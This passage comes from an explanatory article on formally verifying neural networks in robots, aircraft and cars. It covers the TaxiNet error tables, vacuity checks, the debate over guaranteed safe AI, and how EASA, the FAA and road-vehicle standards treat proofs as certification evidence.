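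The first fog model, a standard physical formula, matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. An image model that looks right to people can therefore still be wrong for the network under test.

**Contracts.** Engineers can instead state what the camera system must deliver and verify everything else on that assumption. For example, a contract could require that in daylight, the reported distance to any person within 5 m is wrong by at most 0.2 m. A robot that keeps a reported distance of 1.2 m is then at least 1 m away. Zheng and colleagues want such contracts to require that a system reporting a pedestrian also report its evidence, its uncertainty, where and when the report is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. The system should report "unknown" when those conditions fail.

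A contract states the assumption about the camera explicitly but doesn't prove that the camera meets it. If the camera sometimes violates the contract, the proof gives no estimate of how dangerous the robot is.

**Probabilistic abstractions.** The third approach replaces the camera and its network with a table of error rates. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) applied it to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a picture. For each true position, they counted how often the network reported each possible position. They combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline. Because the method needs only the network's outputs, it works for a network of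 any size.

TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so the researchers made a separate table for each lighting condition. The results below are for 40 steps, with at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts on the centreline facing straight ahead.

| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Worst-case probability of straying |
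|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. If every stretch of 20 steps has an error probability of at most ε, and the conditions at the end of each stretch meet the requirements for the next, then k stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 3%, this bound is 26% after ten stretches and approaches 100% as k grows, so the rule can't support a useful guarantee without a time limit.

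The model also draws a new camera error at every step, independently of earlier errors at the same position. Suppose a camera misses a person in 10% of images, and the robot hits someone only after three misses in a row. Independent errors would cause this in 0.1% of cases. If the misses come from a dirty lens, one miss makes the next much more likely, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

### The robot that never moves

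A controller can satisfy a safety rule without doing its job. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies "always keep 1 m from people", provided nobody walks up to it. The antibiotic proof has the same weakness, because a controller that gives every patient almost no drug never causes an overdose but doesn't treat the infection. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their controller treats patients, since their aim was to demonstrate the proof method.

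Their main theorem covers patients who already have the drug in their blood, but the total it bounds includes only the doses the controller gives. A patient who starts close to the limit could therefore exceed it while the formula's total is well below. The one-dose condition does include the existing drug, so it should support a corrected theorem if the amount of that drug only declines.

Vacuity checks find some errors of this kind. Suppose the rule is "whenever a person is within 2 m, the robot is slow at the next step":

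□(near → ○ slow)

The formula □(near → ○ slow) is vacuously true if nobody ever comes near the robot. To test for this, the verifier replaces "○ slow" with "false" and runs again. The new formula, □(near → false), means that nobody is ever near. If it is also true, the original formula holds whatever the robot's speed, and the engineers probably forgot to put people in the model. Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced automatic checks like this in 1997. They reported that about 20% of formulas were vacuously true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design.

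The standard check doesn't detect the problem with the robot at its charger. If we replace d ≥ 1 with "false" in □(d ≥ 1), the formula becomes false, so the original passes the check. Engineers can instead verify a model of the robot with its motors switched off. If that model also meets every requirement, the robot can satisfy the requirements without doing any work. Adding the requirement "eventually at the dock" would fix this.

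Ghalan and colleagues acknowledge that four of the nine certificates they report are vacuous. The verifier measures how far bad weather moves the steering from its clear-weather value, so in clear weather the difference is always zero.

The requirement limits the average steering change over a whole lap, because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out in the car's path. But averaging also cancels out a long drift to the left against a drift to the right a kilometre later, even though either one could take the car out of its lane.

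On the second road, a network trained only on clear images left the lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. Its average steering change was 69% of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 37% in full-strength low sun. It failed verification because its steering change exceeded the tolerance on weaker blends of the images. The failed laps took place at full strength, so the weaker blends can't have caused them, although Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. The verdict was right, but the requirement missed the lane departures at full strength.

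### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use formal verification against much larger risks than a robot hitting someone. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate can also bound the probability of harm.

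Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model accurately enough. Even a good model needs measurements of the starting conditions, and these are often impossible to get. A guarantee about a physical device also lasts only as long as someone inspects and maintains it.

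Defenders of the proposal, including Nora Ammann, one of its authors, reply that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, and that the model can include its own uncertainty. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. This reply works well when people know which quantities are uncertain. The robot's proof needs only an upper limit on wheel slip, which a cautious engineer can double. But a model can include uncertainty only about things it contains. If it has no doors, the proof doesn't cover a person stepping out of one, however large the allowance for wheel slip. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for an AI system that acts freely in the world than for a robot in a closed warehouse.

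The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Because nobody can verify the most capable models directly, the original plan was to have such a model help experts write the world model and the specification for one particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid, and then help produce a controller with a proof. This restricts the method to settings that people can describe in detail, which avoids part of Dickson's objection but leaves out the open-ended threats he had in mind.

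The plan also includes a fallback in which a simpler backup controller takes over if observations contradict the world model, as in the Simplex architecture. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that engineers should not treat a world model as unquestionable. The fallback works only if the sensors can reveal the error. A robot can measure its wheel slip and stop when it exceeds 5 cm, but if its camera misses a person, it may have no observation that contradicts the model.

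## Do certification authorities accept formal proofs about neural networks?

Authorities accept formal proofs as one possible kind of evidence. There seems to be no public example of an authority approving a neural component based on such a proof, but companies often keep their approval evidence confidential, so unpublished examples could exist.

To decide whether people may use a product, an authority needs more than a mathematical certificate that a model has a property. An inspector who saw both of the delivery robot's certificates would still ask who measured the wheel slip, how well the camera works in the dark and what happens after a software update.

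### How a proof fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. For the delivery robot, the main claim could be that it never hits anyone who is standing still.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every plan stays at least 1.1 m from where the camera reports people | Formal proof about the planner |
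| The robot stays within 0.1 m of its plan | Formal proof about the controller |
| The wheels slip by at most 5 cm per step | Measurements on the building's floors |
| The camera reports everyone nearby to within 0.2 m | Tests with people in the building |

The argument needs all four claims. If the slip limit fails in at most 1 run in 100,000 and the camera claim fails in at most 100 in 100,000, the argument could fail in up to 101 in 100,000. Better proofs can't lower this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the camera claim.

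Real projects mix evidence in a similar way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its engineers set out the safety argument as a diagram. They formally verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar, and added simulations and monitoring during missions. In another project, on a robot arm for catching space debris, some of the 20 requirements seemed to be met in simulation until hardware tests showed the simulation's limits.

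Aviation researchers are trying this approach too. In work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues built a safety argument for a neural system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. They used the "overarching properties", which require that the engineers specified the right behaviour, that the system has that behaviour, and that nothing else in it could cause harm. NASA (2024) lists formal checks of properties among the evidence that could support learned aircraft components.

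### Why aviation's software rules fit networks badly

Aviation authorities usually assess airborne software against the DO-178C standard. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all of the code.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither requirements tracing nor test coverage works as a check on a neural network. Nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. For example, one of Bollig's small networks has a weight of 0.33, and nobody can point to a requirement that makes it 0.33 rather than 0.34. Test coverage fails because a network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, so one test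 can give 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows engineers to replace some tests with proofs if the method is sound. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2019) expected formal methods to eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

The supplement doesn't solve the problem of missing requirements. Engineers can prove individual properties, such as the "clear of conflict" rule for ACAS Xu. But under DO-178C, developers need requirements for everything the software does, and a few proved properties leave most of a network's behaviour unspecified. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, nobody can write the full requirement as a formula.

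### What EASA wants instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which focuses less on how engineers wrote the code and more on how they trained the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to show that their data represent the conditions of use, test the network on independent data, and give numerical bounds on how well it generalises to inputs it has not seen. If developers convert the network to run on an aircraft's computer, they also have to show that the conversion does not degrade its behaviour, because rounding can change a network's answers.

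Initially, EASA will accept only networks trained before deployment on examples with known answers, and it will exclude software at levels A and B.

In a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the role of formal methods. Their example was a network that maintenance staff on the ground would use to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods can help assess whether a network is stable, is robust and behaves as intended, all of which relate to EASA's certification objectives. Collins Aerospace (2023) also lists monotonicity among the properties checked.

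For a bearing, monotonicity could mean that the predicted life never rises when the measured vibration rises and everything else stays the same. A verifier can check this by using two copies of the network, f(v) and f(v′), and searching for inputs where v′ > v and f(v′) > f(v). If none exist, the property holds over the whole input range.

Proving that a network is monotone, stable and robust doesn't show that its predictions are accurate. A network that predicts 1,000 hours for every bearing has all three properties but is useless for maintenance. Evidence of accuracy has to come from data on bearings that wore out, because no exact formula exists for a bearing's life. EASA also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

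In a later research project, EASA described formal methods as an efficient way to meet some certification objectives. The project's test cases included ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers originally created the ACAS Xu networks to compress the system's large tables, so their long use as a benchmark does not mean an authority approved them.

EASA is still preparing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and took comments until 12 August.

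In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants: requirements, verification, robustness tests, data checks, and in-service monitoring. Formal proofs could fit within this list, but EASA does not ask for them.

### The FAA and a cruise-altitude network

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with low-risk functions and using networks that do not change after deployment.

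An early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. It is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of its data and training, and test results. The two then agreed on how Collins could show that the network meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this agreement as based on documentation and performance tests, and do not mention a formal proof.

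Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, told a 2025 conference that the company had chosen a modest function because it wanted to test the certification path itself (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. That is a lot of effort for a function that only gives advice, though later applicants may need less time.

The FAA has also described the characteristics it wants developers to measure. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Formal verification is well suited to bounding this change in output.

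The property needs careful wording, however. Suppose the altitude network can recommend only 34,000 or 36,000 feet. Near the point where the better altitude changes from one to the other, a tiny change in wind must switch the recommendation. The property "a small change in wind never changes the recommendation" is therefore false for any useful version of this network. A better requirement limits the fuel wasted near the switch, but verifying it also requires a model of fuel consumption.

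### A joint standard, still in draft

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would give certification authorities in both places a common basis for assessing neural networks, as DO-178C does for conventional software.

In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

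The standard's first edition will cover only models trained by supervised learning before deployment, and nothing above level C. A planner that could fly an aircraft into a hillside would normally fall under level A or B, so the first edition would not cover it, however good its proof was. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would also need a later edition.

The draft appears to make some provision for formal methods, since EUROCAE (2025) released a video on their use in the standard. The table lists the tasks that formal methods could help with, judging from ForMuLA and the two authorities' stated expectations.

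| Task | What a proof could contribute | What would still need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A bound on how much the output can change | Whether the disturbances are realistic |
| Intended behaviour | Proof of a stated property, such as monotonicity | Accuracy, and any behaviour nobody specified |
| Same behaviour on the aircraft's computer | A bound on rounding differences | Faults in the real hardware |
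| Generalisation | Little, except over regions of input that engineers can define | Performance on independent data |
| Representative data | Little | How the developers collected and checked the data |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the FAA also have different concerns about the draft. EASA needs it in time for its own rules, while the FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. Formal verification could partly address the FAA's concern, because a proof applies to the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

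### Do road-vehicle rules ask for proofs?

Road-vehicle standards mostly call for manufacturers to justify their choice of evidence, and none of the main ones requires a formal proof of a neural network.

| Document | What it covers | Role of formal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Recommends them for higher-risk software |
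| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise when nothing has broken | Allows them alongside scenario tests and statistics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Recommends formal methods among other techniques |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Allows them as evidence |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force since 2021) | Automated lane keeping | Relies on audits, track tests and road tests |

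ISO 21448 is the standard that best fits the problems of a learned planner. A network that steers badly in low sun may have no fault in the usual sense, because every component works as its engineers built it. Manufacturers who follow the standard identify hazardous situations, test them, and search for ones they had not thought of. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Ghalan and colleagues see a difficulty common to these standards. Manufacturers need to list what could go wrong, but the networks that drive best from camera images are the hardest to analyse in that way. Relying on statistics alone instead would require extensive testing. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement on one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres.

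UN Regulation No. 157 contains a requirement that a verifier could almost use directly. When another car cuts in, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to impact, in seconds, is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the speed at which the two cars are closing, in metres per second. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that speed over a distance of v²/12 metres. At speed v, this distance corresponds to v/12 seconds, and the other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking. For v = 10, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

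A formal proof could in principle cover every cut-in above this limit, at every speed and angle in the model. The regulation instead requires the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety analysis and have the car perform selected manoeuvres. In January 2026, government experts agreed on a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, which also relies on a safety case, audits, tests and reports from vehicles in use.

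### What protects a car with a generative planner?

In January 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced Alpamayo, a family of open models for automated driving. According to NVIDIA, the first model has about 10 billion parameters. It uses a diffusion-based component to generate a trajectory from camera images and also writes an explanation of its decision. NVIDIA intends it mainly as a teacher model for car makers to use in training smaller networks that run in the vehicle.

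NVIDIA says its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end network with a separate conventional system that provides safety limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described an evaluator that lets the network drive when confidence in the network's safety is high and otherwise switches to the conventional system, which he called fully traceable.

According to the company, much of the assurance depends on the evaluator and the conventional system. It also depends on the driver, who has to supervise the car. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, but high confidence in the network doesn't establish that the backup could still prevent a collision. "Traceable" is also a weaker claim than "proved". It means engineers can follow how the software reaches a decision, which helps them find errors but doesn't rule them out.

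### Should authorities rely on proofs more?

The argument for proofs is that fog, light and speed vary continuously, so a finite set of tests cannot cover every condition. Ghalan and colleagues verified their steering networks at 133 camera positions in minutes on one graphics processor. Testing ten strengths of a disturbance at each position, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of verification, because no sensible test programme would try every combination, but the proof does cover strengths that nobody tested.

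Speed could matter even more when networks are updated. An engineer at the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told the 2025 conference that he hoped for a way to update networks without repeating the whole certification. Rerunning a proof after every update would cost a manufacturer far less than a programme of flight tests. The manufacturer would still have to check that the requirements and the model of the world were right for the new version.

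An outside assessor could also repeat the proof, but would need the network's weights, which companies may not want to share, and would have to trust the verifier. EASA suggests that AI-based tools may need no separate approval if someone independently checks their full output. By the same reasoning, a verifier that outputs a certificate that a simple program can check should be easier to accept than one that only outputs "yes".

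Zheng and colleagues argue against making large models the trusted part of a system. In their view, a proved property of a network is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to what the whole system has to do. They would focus proofs on contracts, interfaces and monitors, and check the network's output.

Ford objected on different grounds, arguing that authorities should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. On this view, a neural network needs no special kind of evidence, and good tests may be enough. That seems reasonable for an altitude adviser with a pilot in charge, but it is less convincing for a planner that controls the aircraft, because failures must be so rare that tests alone cannot establish their rate.

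Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't follow how they reach decisions. A formal proof may not address this concern. It could show that a system never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's limit, but the pilot would still lack an explanation of why the system recommended 36,000 feet on a particular flight. EASA treats such explanations as a separate requirement.
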